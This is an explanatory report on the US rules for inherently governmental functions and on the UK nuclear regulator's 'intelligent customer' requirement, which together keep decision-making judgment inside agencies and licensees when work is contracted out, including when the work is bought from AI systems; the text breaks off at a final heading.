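# Intelligent customer capability and inherently governmental functions: keeping judgment in-house when work is contracted out

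## What the two rules are and the problem they address

Public agencies and the operators of hazardous plant buy much of their work from outside firms, and two sets of rules limit what they may give up. In the United States, federal law defines an "inherently governmental function" as work so intimately related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. In the United Kingdom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects every licensee, a company that holds a nuclear site licence, to remain an "intelligent customer" of its contractors. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, defines this as the capability to understand where and when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise the work, and review and accept the result.

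The two rules come from different fields and work in different ways, but both address the risk that an organisation may contract out its judgment along with its work without noticing.

### Formal authority and effective judgment

Suppose an official has to choose how her agency will run a benefits programme. A contractor has gathered the facts, worked out the options and drafted the decision memo, including a recommendation. She signs it, and the decision is legally hers. But if she cannot tell which facts the contractor left out, think of options it missed or spot errors in the draft, she has contributed no judgment of her own.

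She has formal authority, the legal power to decide, but lacks effective judgment, the ability to reach her own conclusion for reasons she understands. A record of approvals does not show whether the person signing had that judgment. An expert who checks fifty recommendations and agrees with all of them leaves the same record as a colleague who signs all fifty without being able to follow them.

Something close to this has happened at the top of the US Department of Energy. Guttman (2002), a lawyer and long-standing critic of federal contracting, described two inquiries into the department in *Who's Doing Work for Government?*, his testimony to a Senate committee. In 1980 a Senate subcommittee counted about 20,000 federal employees and 100,000 to 200,000 contract workers there, and concluded from the department's own papers that "it is hard to understand what, if anything, is left for officials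 to do". A decade later Senator David Pryor found that the Secretary of Energy did not know that contractors were writing his testimony to Congress. Guttman had worked for Pryor on such inquiries, so his account is hardly neutral. Pryor's finding also does not show that the Secretary would have chosen different words.

Every senior official relies on other people's drafts, many of them written by civil servants. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), usually cited as Policy Letter 11-01, explains why it matters if a contractor writes them instead. Under this guidance, government action should result from "informed, independent judgments" by officials who answer to the President and work under laws on federal employees' conduct. Those laws apply to contractors in a weaker form or not at all. Guttman describes a case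 in which the Department of Energy hired a contractor to promote a controversial change to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty before Congress, unaware that the contractor was also reporting back to the foreign beneficiaries of the change.

### Reserving the act, keeping the capability

The US rule reserves certain acts for officials, such as awarding a federal contract, deciding agency policy and sentencing someone to prison. An agency that lets a contractor do any of these breaks the rule, however well the contractor does it.

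Under the UK rule, ONR accepts that contractors will do work that affects nuclear safety, provided that the licensee keeps a core safety capability, meaning enough knowledge, experience and people of its own to control nuclear safety at all times. ONR prefers these people to be direct employees where possible, but it will count some contractors' workers ("embedded contractors") towards the capability if the licensee trains, assesses and manages them as it does its own staff. Who employs a person is therefore only one consideration in the UK, whereas it is decisive in the US for reserved work.

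Reserving acts for officials makes compliance easy to check, because an auditor can see from documents who signed a contract or voted on the selection board. But the official with the benefits memo would pass that audit, because she did perform the act. A capability requirement more directly addresses the expertise she lacks, but it is vaguer. No document proves that an organisation has enough expertise, and an organisation can lose its expertise over ten years without anyone breaking a rule on any particular day.

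The two rules overlap somewhat, since Policy Letter 11-01 also contains a capability requirement for some work. That idea appeared early in American policy, disappeared, and later returned.

### The American history

The federal preference for buying came first. *Inherently Governmental Functions* (Hoe, Fenster and Dyschkant, 2018), a legal memorandum for a panel reviewing defence procurement, traces it to a 1955 bulletin from the Bureau of the Budget, now the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The bulletin announced that the government would not start or carry on a commercial activity if private business could supply the product or service. In July 1961 President Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, for criteria to decide what to contract out, and raised the question of how extensive contracting affected the government's own research capability.

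In his April 1962 report, Bell recommended that the government keep relying heavily on contractors. But according to a history quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), the government needed enough competence of its own to keep contractors' technical advice from becoming de facto technical decision-making. Bell thought that competence was already eroding, partly because contractors were competing for the same scarce people. His remedies included more significant work for government laboratories, more authority for their directors, and higher salaries. He also saw that a series of contracts, each fully justified on its merits, might together erode the government's ability to manage its research programmes.

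Hoe and colleagues credit Bell with introducing the phrase "inherently governmental". He said that regulation, and technical work bound up with military operations, were "likely to call for a direct Federal capability". The term began as part of an argument for keeping expertise and only later grew into a list of reserved acts.

OMB Circular A-76, the standing policy on commercial services, followed in 1966. Its 1979 version gave the first detailed definition of an inherently governmental function. The definition covered discretionary use of government authority, control of public money and entitlements, and "in-house core capabilities" in research, development and testing. The 1983 version left out the in-house capabilities, so from then on the definition covered only acts. Hoe and colleagues found no explanation for the omission.

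It was also not very clear. GAO's *Government Contracting*, a report by Congress's auditors from the early 1990s, found no clear definition in any of the documents the auditors reviewed. In 1992, OMB's procurement office issued a policy letter to help agencies decide which functions were inherently governmental, and the copy the Clinton White House posted already has the phrase about informed, independent judgments. In 1996, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, adopted the policy as a flat ban on using contracts for inherently governmental functions.

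Congress put the definition into statute with the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, Congress wanted agencies to list the commercial work their employees were doing, and defined inherently governmental functions mainly to distinguish them from commercial ones, rather than to protect in-house work.

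Ten years later Congress returned to Bell's concern in section 321 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2009, which required OMB to produce a single definition of an inherently governmental function. OMB also had to set criteria for identifying both "critical" functions and the positions that agencies must fill with government staff to keep enough expertise to perform their missions and oversee contractors. A presidential memorandum of March 2009 stated that the line between governmental and commercial work had become blurred.

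The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of OMB, published a draft policy letter in March 2010 and received comments from more than 30,350 respondents, nearly all of whom sent form letters. About 30,000 copies of one letter urged the office to widen the definition of inherently governmental functions to include critical functions and "closely associated" functions, such as support for policy development, that come near to official decisions. Some 240 copies of another warned that the policy would scare managers away from legitimate contracting. The final policy letter, published on 12 September 2011 and effective a month later, kept the FAIR Act definition. It placed capability in the separate category of critical functions, which contractors may share as long as the agency keeps enough internal capability to stay in control. This compromise left expertise on a weaker footing than in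 1979, when OMB counted some of it as inherently governmental in its own right.

### The British history

The UK rule is newer and grew out of staff cuts. In 1996 the government privatised the more modern nuclear power stations as part of British Energy and kept the older Magnox stations in state ownership. *The United Kingdom's National Report* (1998), by the Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated nuclear safety, describes licensees that were employing fewer people and using more contractors. The regulator warned that "contractorisation" moved knowledge and experience from the licensee to a third party, but said that contracting had caused no major difficulties so far and that the existing licence gave it sufficient powers over changes in staffing.

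By 1999 the regulator had changed its mind about those powers. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *The United Kingdom's National Report* (2001), it had been controlling reorganisations through voluntary agreements and through licence conditions meant for quality assurance and changes to plant. Licensees were reorganising faster and on a larger scale, and there were signs that they resisted regulatory involvement where it might delay their commercial objectives. At the end of July 1999 the regulator added Licence Condition 36 to all nuclear site licences. Its main provisions took effect in April 2000, which gave licensees time to prepare. Licensees now had to consider how a reorganisation would affect safety before making it, and the regulator could block it until satisfied.

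An audit of British Energy's two licensees in the same year partly supports the concern. The auditors found no significant short-term problems but were worried about the medium and longer term. They wanted the companies to stop cutting staff until they could match people to the projected workload, and to adopt policies on why, when and how to use contractors that considered "intelligent customer" requirements, among other things.

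According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Laurence Williams, then the chief nuclear inspector, told a parliamentary committee that outsourcing and staff cuts had put pressure on all the nuclear companies, and that he saw no significant difference between the public and private sectors. State-owned British Nuclear Fuels had also been under pressure to cut management layers and staff.

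The condition now covers more than change. ONR's *LC 36*, an inspection guide of April 2026, reproduces the current text, which opens with a standing duty to provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources for safe operation. The guide also warns inspectors about "salami slicing", which means carrying out a significant reorganisation through a series of minor proposals. Bell described much the same danger in 1962.

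### Whom the rules bind, and how tightly

The UK's Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires ONR to attach to each site licence the conditions needed for safety. Licence Condition 36 applies to the whole licensee, including its head office, whether the state or a private company owns it. If ONR directs a licensee to halt a reorganisation, the licensee may not resume it without ONR's consent.

The phrase "intelligent customer", however, does not appear in the condition. It comes from ONR's guidance to inspectors on judging whether a licensee is capable enough, and the inspection guide for the condition states that it is neither exhaustive nor mandatory. A licensee that falls short of the guidance has therefore not automatically broken the law, but it still has to convince an inspector that it is capable enough.

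The American arrangement has more layers, and it is less clear who enforces it. The FAIR Act covers executive departments, military departments and independent establishments, with exemptions that include government corporations and agencies with fewer than 100 full-time employees. The FAR, a regulation, contains the ban on contracts for inherently governmental work. Circular A-76 and Policy Letter 11-01 are policy guidance from OMB, and the letter is addressed to the heads of civilian departments and agencies. Each agency first judges its own functions. OMB can review that judgment, and an interested party can challenge an entry on the agency's list of commercial activities. The Congressional Research Service noted in December 2014 that even if a judge declared a function inherently governmental under a constitutional test, the executive branch might still be free to contract it out.

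In both countries, the provisions that deal most directly with effective judgment are in guidance. In the US, the pre-emption clause of Policy Letter 11-01 bars contractor work so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. The FAIR Act's definition does not go that far. ONR's guidance probably counts for more in practice than the US clause, although the two look similar in rank on paper, because the people who apply it come from outside the organisation and are backed by a licence condition. A US agency applies the pre-emption clause largely to itself.

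### Why buying AI raises the question again

A contractor that guards a building or runs a cafeteria does not affect how officials reason. But when an agency buys an AI model, or a service built on one, it is now often buying the analysis or recommendation itself, such as a digest of the evidence or a ranking of applicants with a draft decision attached. The FAIR Act definition does not normally include gathering information for officials or giving them advice and recommendations, so a rule that reserves certain acts for officials may never apply as long as a human signs the decision. The pre-emption clause seems more likely to apply, since a draft that needs only a signature is about as close to a final agency product as a vendor's work can get. But the remedy in Policy Letter 11-01 is to have enough trained federal employees to evaluate the contractor's work independently, and an agency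 may well have bought the system in order to employ fewer of the people who could do that.

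## Deciding which work US agencies may contract out

Before hiring a contractor, a US official has to classify the work. She starts with the statutory definition of an inherently governmental function, checks whether the work is on a list of reserved functions, and applies two tests if it isn't. Even work that passes both tests may have to stay in-house if the contractor would do so much of it that the agency no longer makes its own decision.

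### The statutory definition

The FAIR Act definition depends on how "intimately" a function relates to the public interest, which on its own decides very little. Congress therefore added that the term covers functions requiring discretion in applying federal authority, or value judgments in making decisions for the government, including judgments about money and entitlements. It also listed five kinds of act:

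- binding the United States to take or not take some action, by contract, policy, regulation, order or otherwise;
- determining, protecting and advancing US interests through military or diplomatic action, court proceedings, contract management or other means;
- significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons;
- commissioning, appointing, directing or controlling federal officers or employees;
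- exerting ultimate control over federal property, including the collection and spending of federal money.

The Act normally excludes ministerial and internal work, such as sorting mail, from inherently governmental functions, along with information and advice for officials. The exclusion for advice is very broad because it can cover everything in an official's file except her decision. But the word "normally" allows some exceptions, and the pre-emption clause depends on them.

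Congress has also classified some jobs by name, not always in ways one would expect from the definition. The Congressional Research Service found statutes that treat preparing agency strategic plans, operating the Army Corps of Engineers' hydroelectric plants, and instructing at a federal law enforcement training centre as inherently governmental. Classification evidently depends on political choices as well as the nature of the work. President Clinton designated air traffic control inherently governmental in December 2000, and President George W. Bush removed the designation in June 2002. In 2011 a federal appeals court concluded from a 2003 amendment that Congress regarded some air traffic control as commercial.

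### The two tests

Policy Letter 11-01 sets out a procedure for applying the definition. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy wrote it for civilian agencies and extended it to defence agencies in February 2012. An official compares the function with the definition, looks for a statute that reserves it for the government, and checks the 24 examples in Appendix A. If the function matches any of these, she may not consider contracting it out. If neither a statute nor the list settles the question, she applies two tests, and a function that meets either one is inherently governmental.

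Under the "nature of the function" test, federal employees must do any work that exercises the sovereign powers of the United States, however little discretion it involves. Examples are arresting someone and representing the country in an intergovernmental body. The test mostly confirms the obvious cases. Some commenters on the draft letter doubted that the word "sovereign" would help, and the office conceded that the test's value "may be limited".

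Under the "exercise of discretion" test, a function is inherently governmental if the contractor's discretion would commit the government to one course of action where at least two exist, and if existing policies or orders do not already constrain the choice. To count as constraints, those policies or orders must specify a range of acceptable decisions and subject the contractor's decisions to meaningful oversight and, whenever necessary, an official's final approval.

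For example, deciding what surplus government property to sell and on what terms is on the reserved list. But an agency may let a contractor negotiate and choose the sale price within a range that the agency has set. The range limits how much the contractor's judgment can affect the outcome.

Contractors may therefore use a good deal of discretion. They can choose research methods, decide whom to consult, emphasise some conclusions over others and recommend an action. Under the test, they may develop options or carry out a decision as long as they have no authority to choose the overall course and an official can override them.

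Policy Letter 11-01 has stricter wording on oversight than the 2003 version of Circular A-76, though the two tests are otherwise almost the same. The circular accepted "final approval or regular oversight by agency officials", so an official's signature alone could satisfy it. The policy letter requires meaningful oversight in every case and treats final approval as an addition to it.

### When help pre-empts the decision

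A contractor can pass both tests and still leave officials with nothing to decide. The pre-emption clause covers this case because it protects officials' "decision-making process" as well as their authority.

According to the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, a contractor may draft a price negotiation memorandum, the document that justifies the price an agency agrees to pay, for an official to approve. But the approval cannot be a "rubber stamp", which the office described as a case where the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot independently evaluate the draft or consider alternatives to it. In that case, the official has formal authority but cannot exercise effective judgment.

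An agency can avoid pre-emption by spelling out the contractor's responsibilities in the statement of work and having federal employees oversee the result. It must have enough trained employees to evaluate the work independently throughout the contract. The agency should also consider time pressure and working conditions, because an official who could evaluate a 400-page analysis in two months may be unable to do so in two days. Sometimes the only remedy is for federal employees to do the work, as in the letter's example of security in a volatile area, where an official cannot anticipate events well enough to specify acceptable conduct.

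Closer supervision, however, can create a different legal problem. Without statutory permission, agencies may not enter into "personal services" contracts, under which contractor staff appear to be, in effect, government employees. Such contracts get around the civil service hiring laws. Under the letter, an agency that could keep control only by supervising a contractor's staff as though they were its own should not contract the work out at all. ONR takes nearly the opposite position on embedded contractors, whom a UK licensee has to manage like its own staff.

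The clause sets no threshold for how extensive a contractor's role may be or how close its work may come to the final product. That is probably unavoidable, because a draft that merely assists a decision in one office might pre-empt it in another. The agency that wants to hire the contractor therefore has to decide for itself how much the contractor may do.

### Three categories of work

The letter covers inherently governmental functions, functions closely associated with them, and critical functions. Contractors may perform the last two kinds under certain conditions. Appendix B gives examples of closely associated functions. Before contracting these out, civilian agencies subject to the FAIR Act must give "special consideration" to using federal employees.

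The examples below show inherently governmental and closely associated functions side by side. They come from a chart that the Office of Federal Procurement Policy published with the letter.

| Area of work | Federal employees only | Closely associated work that contractors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Setting budget policy and programme priorities | Fact finding, workforce models and cost studies |
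| Policy and regulation | Determining the content and application of policies and regulations | Analyses, feasibility studies, strategy options and drafts |
| Hiring | Interviewing and selecting federal employees | Screening résumés under agency guidelines |
| Choosing a contractor | Voting on the selection board, judging whether prices are reasonable, awarding the contract | Preparing the technical evaluation, advising the board, drafting the price memorandum |
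| Managing a contractor | Ordering changes, approving performance evaluations, ending the contract | Collecting information and recommending a performance rating |

There is no list of example critical functions, because which functions are critical depends on an agency's mission and can change over time. The letter suggests that analysing burdensome areas of tax law might be critical for the office that represents taxpayers inside the Internal Revenue Service. Work can be both critical and closely associated, because the two categories address different risks. A contractor doing closely associated work could interfere with a particular official decision, while contracting out critical work could cause the agency to lose control of its mission.

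An agency that contracts out closely associated work takes on the duties in Appendix C. It must:

- set ranges of acceptable decisions in the contract, and a process for reviewing what the contractor decides;
- assign enough qualified employees to watch that the work does not expand into reserved functions;
- check that this supervision does not turn the contract into one for personal services;
- identify contractors and their documents wherever Congress or the public might mistake them for the government's;
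- avoid or mitigate conflicts of interest.

Appendix A reserves the drafting of congressional testimony and of replies to letters from Congress, but drafting a regulation is only closely associated work. A contractor may therefore draft a rule that binds millions of people but not a letter explaining it to a senator, even though the rule seems to call for at least as much official judgment.

### Why agencies judge each activity separately

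Most of the entries in the two appendices name broad functions, but the letter encourages agencies to classify the activities within them. Choosing a contractor, for example, includes awarding the contract, which is inherently governmental, and preparing the technical evaluation, which is closely associated with inherently governmental functions. It also includes making sure the right documents are in the contract file, which is neither.

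The Office of Federal Procurement Policy added this caution after commenters complained that its draft used "function", "activity" and "position" interchangeably. An agency that judges a whole function at once might needlessly keep routine filing in-house because it belongs to contract award, or wrongly let a contractor award contracts because most of the surrounding work is routine. According to the Congressional Research Service's October 2011 analysis, the approach in the office's letter could lead agencies to break up existing functions and jobs so that the appropriate people perform each part.

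One risk is that an agency could divide a decision into ten activities, find that a contractor may perform nine, and leave an official with little to do but sign. Bell's 1962 warning about series of contracts also applies within a single contract. The pre-emption clause is the main safeguard because it concerns the contractor's involvement as a whole.

As a further safeguard, the chart classifies the technical evaluation and the price memorandum as closely associated work only if the government has enough time and knowledge to evaluate alternative recommendations independently and decide which is best. The same memorandum could therefore be acceptable contractor work at one agency and not at another, so an agency has to consider its own staff when classifying such work.

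### What the contract file must establish

Before awarding a contract, the agency must confirm that the work includes nothing reserved for federal employees and that it will be able to manage the contractor. For services above the simplified acquisition threshold (a dollar limit below which agencies may use simpler buying procedures), the contract file must include this confirmation. The agency head, or a designated official from the part of the agency that needs the work, gives it to the contracting officer.

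The file should also contain an analysis establishing at least five things:

1. The function is not in Appendix A and does not otherwise qualify as inherently governmental, taking the two tests into account where necessary.
2. No statute reserves the function for federal employees.
3. The contractor's role is not so extensive that it would pre-empt or inappropriately restrict senior management's ability to develop options or take a different course.
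4. If the function is closely associated, the agency has given special consideration to using its own employees, can give the contract special management attention, and will follow Appendix C.
5. If the function is critical, the agency has enough internal capability to control its mission and operations.

An agency can mostly settle the first two points by looking things up, although the tests can make the first one harder. The other three require predicting how the agency will work with the contractor, and are the most likely to end up as boilerplate. A reviewer cannot check a bare statement that "the agency has sufficient capability." A more useful file would name the employees who will evaluate the contractor's work and explain what qualifies them, although the letter does not require that much detail.

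After awarding a contract, agencies should keep reviewing what the contractor actually does. If a contractor has started doing inherently governmental work, the agency must take prompt corrective action. It can sometimes regain control by using its own experts to strengthen oversight. If that fails, it must bring the work in-house on an accelerated schedule, which may mean declining to extend the contract or ending part of it.

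### A worked example: help with a regulation

Suppose an agency has to write a safety regulation for portable heaters and wants to hire a consultancy. "Help with a regulation" is too broad to classify, so the responsible official divides the work into four activities.

The consultancy first studies the market by counting manufacturers, collecting sales and injury figures, and finding out what safety devices cost. This is gathering information, which the FAIR Act normally excludes from the definition of an inherently governmental function. If the study goes on to analyse which safety requirements would be feasible, it becomes analysis in support of a regulation, which is closely associated work. The agency must then apply Appendix C and consider using its own staff. It should ask early on whether the consultancy also works for heater manufacturers.

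The consultancy next writes an options paper. Developing strategy options is closely associated with inherently governmental functions, and under the discretion test a contractor may do it if it cannot choose among the options. But the consultancy chooses which options the agency sees. If it offers three kinds of automatic cut-off switch and never mentions a limit on surface temperature, the official will pick a switch. To stay in control, the agency needs somebody who knows enough about heaters to notice the omission. It also helps if the statement of work requires the consultancy to list the options it rejected and explain why.

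The consultancy then drafts the regulation. This is also closely associated work, but Appendix B describes support for developing regulations as work done "pursuant to specific policy direction", so it matters what the agency has decided before drafting begins. If it has already decided that every heater must switch off when it tips over, the drafter puts that decision into legal language. If it has decided only that heaters should be safer, the drafter will have to settle which heaters the rule covers, how far one can tip and how long manufacturers have to comply. Those are policy decisions, and officials may not notice that the drafter has made them.

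The final choice of what the regulation requires is inherently governmental, so no contractor may make it. This choice falls within the first of the FAIR Act's five kinds of act, and Appendix A lists determining the content of regulations as an example.

An agency with no engineer might receive the study, the options and the draft from the same consultancy a week before a deadline. The official would still sign the regulation, but she would have no independent source of facts and neither the means nor the time to develop another option. This looks like the situation the pre-emption clause describes, even though each activity is in the right category on the analysis above.

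The agency could fix this without giving up the contract. It could have its own staff write the options paper or hire an engineer before the work starts. It could also approve the policy in writing before drafting begins and leave enough time in the schedule to reject the draft.

### The objections to the 2011 letter

The two form-letter campaigns against the draft opposed it for opposite reasons. The larger one wanted more work reserved for federal employees. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy replied that a ban on contracting out work closely associated with inherently governmental functions would deprive agencies of expertise they need. Its main example was federally funded research and development centres, which do a lot of this work. These are outside organisations that meet long-term research needs which the government and ordinary contractors cannot meet as well. The office thought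 that agencies could manage the risk by considering their own employees first and supervising contractors closely.

It did make some concessions on the list of reserved functions, adding combat, certain security operations, the selection of grant recipients, decisions on whether prices are reasonable, and final determinations about contractors' performance.

A few commenters proposed a third, "principal-agent" test, which would have reserved work for government staff if difficulty controlling a contractor would create serious risks. The office rejected it, saying it would identify much the same functions as the other two tests and confuse people. That answer is not very convincing, because the two adopted tests do not capture difficulty of control well. This difficulty is what separates the heater agency without an engineer from one with three. The pre-emption clause does capture it, but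 in vaguer terms.

In response to concerns like those of the smaller campaign, the office changed the title from "Work Reserved for Performance by Federal Government Employees" to one that also covers managing contractors. It also added a statement that reliance on contractors "is not, by itself, a cause for concern". But it refused to add a long discussion of commercial work, because recent studies had found no general reluctance to use contractors. Small businesses also worried about losing work, and the office told agencies to generally give small businesses' contracts lower priority for review unless the work was inherently governmental or threatened the agency's control.

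In the more technical comments, which may matter most for effective judgment, some people wanted the discretion test to focus on how much discretion officials keep instead of how much the contractor gets. The office agreed that both matter and added that circumstances such as time constraints can limit an official's power of final approval. The test therefore covers cases where an official has full legal power to reject a contractor's work but has no time to read it.

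Congress was divided along similar lines. The Congressional Research Service's analysis of the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's letter describes two rival bills from 2011. One would have reserved critical functions, and those closely associated with inherently governmental ones, for federal employees. The other would have required agencies to obtain most goods and services from the private sector when it could provide them, except for inherently governmental work and national defence.

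### Who can enforce the rule

By its own terms, the letter creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, its agencies or its officers, and no basis for challenging what an agency does or fails to do. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2014 that the letter arguably lacks the force of law.

The FAR's ban is stronger because the government adopted the regulation through public notice and comment, which makes it generally binding. But agencies may deviate from the FAR under certain conditions, for one contract or a class of contracts. The FAR also describes its definition as "a policy determination, not a legal determination", which gives judges little reason to overrule an agency.

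A company that objects to a planned contract can file a bid protest with GAO, which also gives agencies advisory opinions on spending. In both roles, GAO decides whether work is inherently governmental by asking whether the contractor would exercise substantial discretion or make value judgments. In 1991 it considered a Nuclear Regulatory Commission plan to have a contractor write, administer and grade the licensing tests for reactor operators, and recommend who should get a licence. GAO found that this work was not inherently governmental, because the commission's guidelines were so detailed that they left the contractor no discretion, and agency staff would make the licensing decisions.

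That reasoning follows the discretion test closely and shows the test's limits. Detailed guidelines do constrain a contractor. But GAO's reasoning, as the Congressional Research Service reports it, depends on the guidelines and on who makes the final decision, not on whether commission staff could have spotted a badly graded test.

GAO also tends to judge activities in context. In 1982 the General Services Administration, which buys and manages property and services for other agencies, proposed to contract out seven tasks in its audits of transport bills. GAO classified two as inherently governmental, including asking US attorneys to collect debts, and two as commercial, such as notifying carriers of overcharges. It could not classify the remaining three from the descriptions it had. Similarly, GAO has decided that preparing congressional testimony for an agency is inherently governmental,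 but that a contractor may provide writing and editing once the government has settled its position.

GAO's bid-protest decisions are recommendations. An agency that declines to follow one must notify GAO, which then informs four congressional committees. A dissatisfied protester can take the case to the Court of Federal Claims.

Courts have mostly been reluctant to second-guess agencies. In 1985 the claims court accepted that coining money is inherently governmental, but left the US Mint to decide whether stamping blank discs counts as coining. In 1989 and 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington found that challengers alleging breaches of Circular A-76 lacked standing, the stake in a dispute that a party needs to sue. Another appeals court said in 1999 that a function is not inherently governmental unless the contractor can make decisions that bind the agency. On that reading, the heater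 consultancy's work could never count as inherently governmental, because nothing it writes binds anyone until an official signs.

In an older case, *Sierra Club v. Lynn* (1974), an appeals court gave more weight to effective judgment, stressing that the agency had independently performed its "judgmental functions" despite the contractor's involvement. The Congressional Research Service cites the case among those outside procurement law, so the ruling does not show that a court would enforce the pre-emption clause.

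Constitutional challenges are narrower and may leave the contract in place. If a private company effectively issues a regulation, a court may refuse to let the government apply it to private individuals. A heater manufacturer that believed a consultancy had written the regulation might make this argument, but it would have to explain why the official's signature did not make the regulation the government's own. A company that runs a prison owes prisoners the same constitutional rights as the government would.

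### The 2026 rewrite of the FAR

The FAR, the binding part of this system, is changing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul that would keep only provisions required by statute or otherwise necessary for simplicity, effective procurement, or economic and national security. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) covers inherently governmental functions and is one of twelve proposed rules that together rewrite the whole regulation. The council brings together OMB's procurement office, the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA.

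The proposal moves the policy from subpart 7.5, under acquisition planning, to a new subpart 37.3, under service contracts. The FAR Council reasons that planners cannot prepare a service contract without knowing which work contractors may legally perform. It says its changes streamline the service-contract rules without altering policy in substance. The new location may still matter for software, which an agency can buy as a product instead of a service.

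The proposed text keeps the ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions but replaces "contracts shall not be used" with a rule that agencies "must not award a contract" for them. Read literally, the new ban applies when a contract is awarded, while the old one also covered what happened later under a lawful contract. The proposal addresses that later period separately, by requiring agencies to administer contracts actively so that the work does not expand into reserved functions.

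Other parts of the proposal are close to Policy Letter 11-01. The proposal requires agencies to have procedures for determining in writing, each time someone submits a statement of work to the contracting officer, that none of the functions are inherently governmental. The determination should emphasise how far the circumstances restrict the discretion, decision-making responsibility or accountability of the officials who use the contractor's work. This provision directs attention to the same problem as the pre-emption clause and would have the force of regulation. The proposal also requires special oversight of contracts for recommendations and analyses that can influence government decisions.

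However, the proposed subpart's list of reserved functions is older than the letter. Its 20 examples closely match those in the 2010 draft, which kept the FAR's existing list, and omit most of what the procurement office added in 2011, including combat, the selection of grant recipients and decisions on whether prices are reasonable. The list is not exclusive, so an agency could still treat these functions as reserved, but an official who reads only the FAR would not find them. The subpart also omits the letter's two tests.

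The FAR Council would delete subpart 37.5, on management oversight of service contracts, because it says no statute requires the subpart and its policy is "rather generic" and not specific to services. The new subpart 37.3 would still require agencies to assign enough qualified employees to oversee contractors, particularly when the work supports policy or decisions. Agencies would also have to ensure that contractors' documents are marked or their involvement is disclosed. A neighbouring subpart would forbid advisory contracts for policy-making or decision-making work that is the direct responsibility of officials.

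The proposal would also remove the FAR's provisions on using Circular A-76 to choose between contractors and government staff, because Congress has blocked new A-76 competitions since 2008.

The council scheduled the proposal for publication on 23 June 2026, with 30 days for comments. The proposal is not binding until the council makes it final, but in fiscal year 2025 the council issued model deviations to replace each part of the FAR until formal rulemaking, so an agency may already have stopped using the old text. Policy Letter 11-01 rests on separate legal authority, and a change to the FAR would not withdraw it. The council does not mention the letter in its explanation for moving subpart 7.5. An official preparing a contract file should confirm which FAR text the agency follows and whether OMB still has the letter in force, because the two tests and the pre-emption clause appear in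 the letter but not in the proposed subpart.

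## Keeping enough federal staff to control contracted work

An agency can classify every part of a contract correctly and still have nobody who can judge the contracted work. Policy Letter 11-01 therefore also directs agencies to keep their own expertise. This part of the US policy resembles the UK's intelligent customer rule and applies most strongly to critical functions, the work an agency needs to perform its mission and stay in control of its operations.

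### What "sufficient internal capability" requires

According to the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, "sufficient internal capability" to control a critical function generally means having an adequate number of positions filled by federal employees with the training, experience and expertise to:

- understand what the agency requires;
- formulate alternatives;
- manage the work product and answer for it;
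- continue critical operations if the contractor defaults, using the agency's own staff, another contractor or both.

The agency also needs enough expertise to oversee any contractors who support its employees.

Formulating alternatives is probably the hardest of these, because it takes more knowledge to notice a missing option than to spot an error in a contractor's paper. Planning for default is also harder than it looks. The agency may intend to hire another contractor, but someone has to tell the replacement what to do, which is difficult if everyone who understood the work worked for the firm that failed.

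The letter sets no minimum number of staff. Officials decide case by case and must consider at least five factors. The questions in this table are examples of what a reviewer might ask about each factor, and the letter does not require them.

| Factor | A question for the agency |
|---|---|
| The agency's mission | Which decisions would suffer first if the contractor's work were poor? |
| The complexity of the function and its need for specialised skill | Which employees could explain the contractor's method to an outsider? |
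| The current strength of in-house expertise | Who has done this work themselves, and how recently? |
| The size and capability of the acquisition workforce | How many other contracts does each overseer handle? |
| The effect of contractor default on the mission | How long could the work stop, and who would restart it? |

Agencies also have to think about where their future experts will come from. The letter tells them to give federal employees enough of the work to build knowledge and skills, provide continuity and retain institutional knowledge. An agency that contracts out all its cost estimating will eventually have nobody on staff who has made an estimate, and will then struggle to tell a good one from a bad one.

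If a hiring ceiling or a tight budget leaves too few employees for the work they should be doing, the agency must take "appropriate action". Some commenters on the draft letter thought the analysis should depend only on the nature of the work, not on ceilings. The procurement office kept the reference to ceilings because officials have to deal with them in practice.

### Applying Appendix C

An agency that contracts out closely associated work, such as drafting a regulation, also takes on the duties in Appendix C. For the portable-heater regulation, the contract might let the consultancy choose which laboratories to consult but require it to ask the agency before assuming an acceptable injury rate. The contract would also specify when an official reviews the work, because the agency has to set up the review process in advance.

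The employees the agency assigns need expertise "to administer or perform the work". The word "or" is a weakness because it seems to let an agency assign a contract administrator who knows nothing about heaters. But under Appendix C these employees should also notice if the consultancy is undermining the integrity of the agency's decision-making, and an administrator who cannot follow the engineering is unlikely to notice.

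The letter also requires federal managers and employees who rely on contractors to take steps to ensure that the agency's final action reflects the independent conclusions of officials. They must look more closely at advice, reports and analyses that could influence their own decisions. Agencies must review their procedures and train staff at least every two years, and all but the smallest must name a senior official accountable for the policy.

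### The yearly inventories

Agencies that review contracts one at a time can miss the gradual loss of control that Bell warned about in 1962. In 2008 Congress responded by requiring the Defense Department to compile a yearly inventory of its service contracts, and it extended the requirement to civilian agencies in an appropriations act for fiscal year 2010. An inventory shows managers how much contracted work each part of the agency uses, and what kind. In November 2010 the procurement office told civilian agencies to pay particular attention to "special interest functions", such as professional and technical support, where it saw a higher risk of losing control.

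The inventory data are fairly crude because officials code each contract by its main product or service, as GAO's *DHS Service Contracts* (2020), an audit of the Department of Homeland Security, notes. A large computer-support contract that includes a little policy drafting would appear only as computer support. A manager can use the inventory to decide which contracts to read, but she has to read them to find out what other work they include.

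The early civilian inventories were also incomplete. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov's summary of a GAO audit, 48 of 49 agencies filed lists for fiscal year 2011, covering $126 billion of services. The General Services Administration under-reported its contracts by nearly $6.4 billion because it misinterpreted or did not follow OMB's guidance.

### Restoring control

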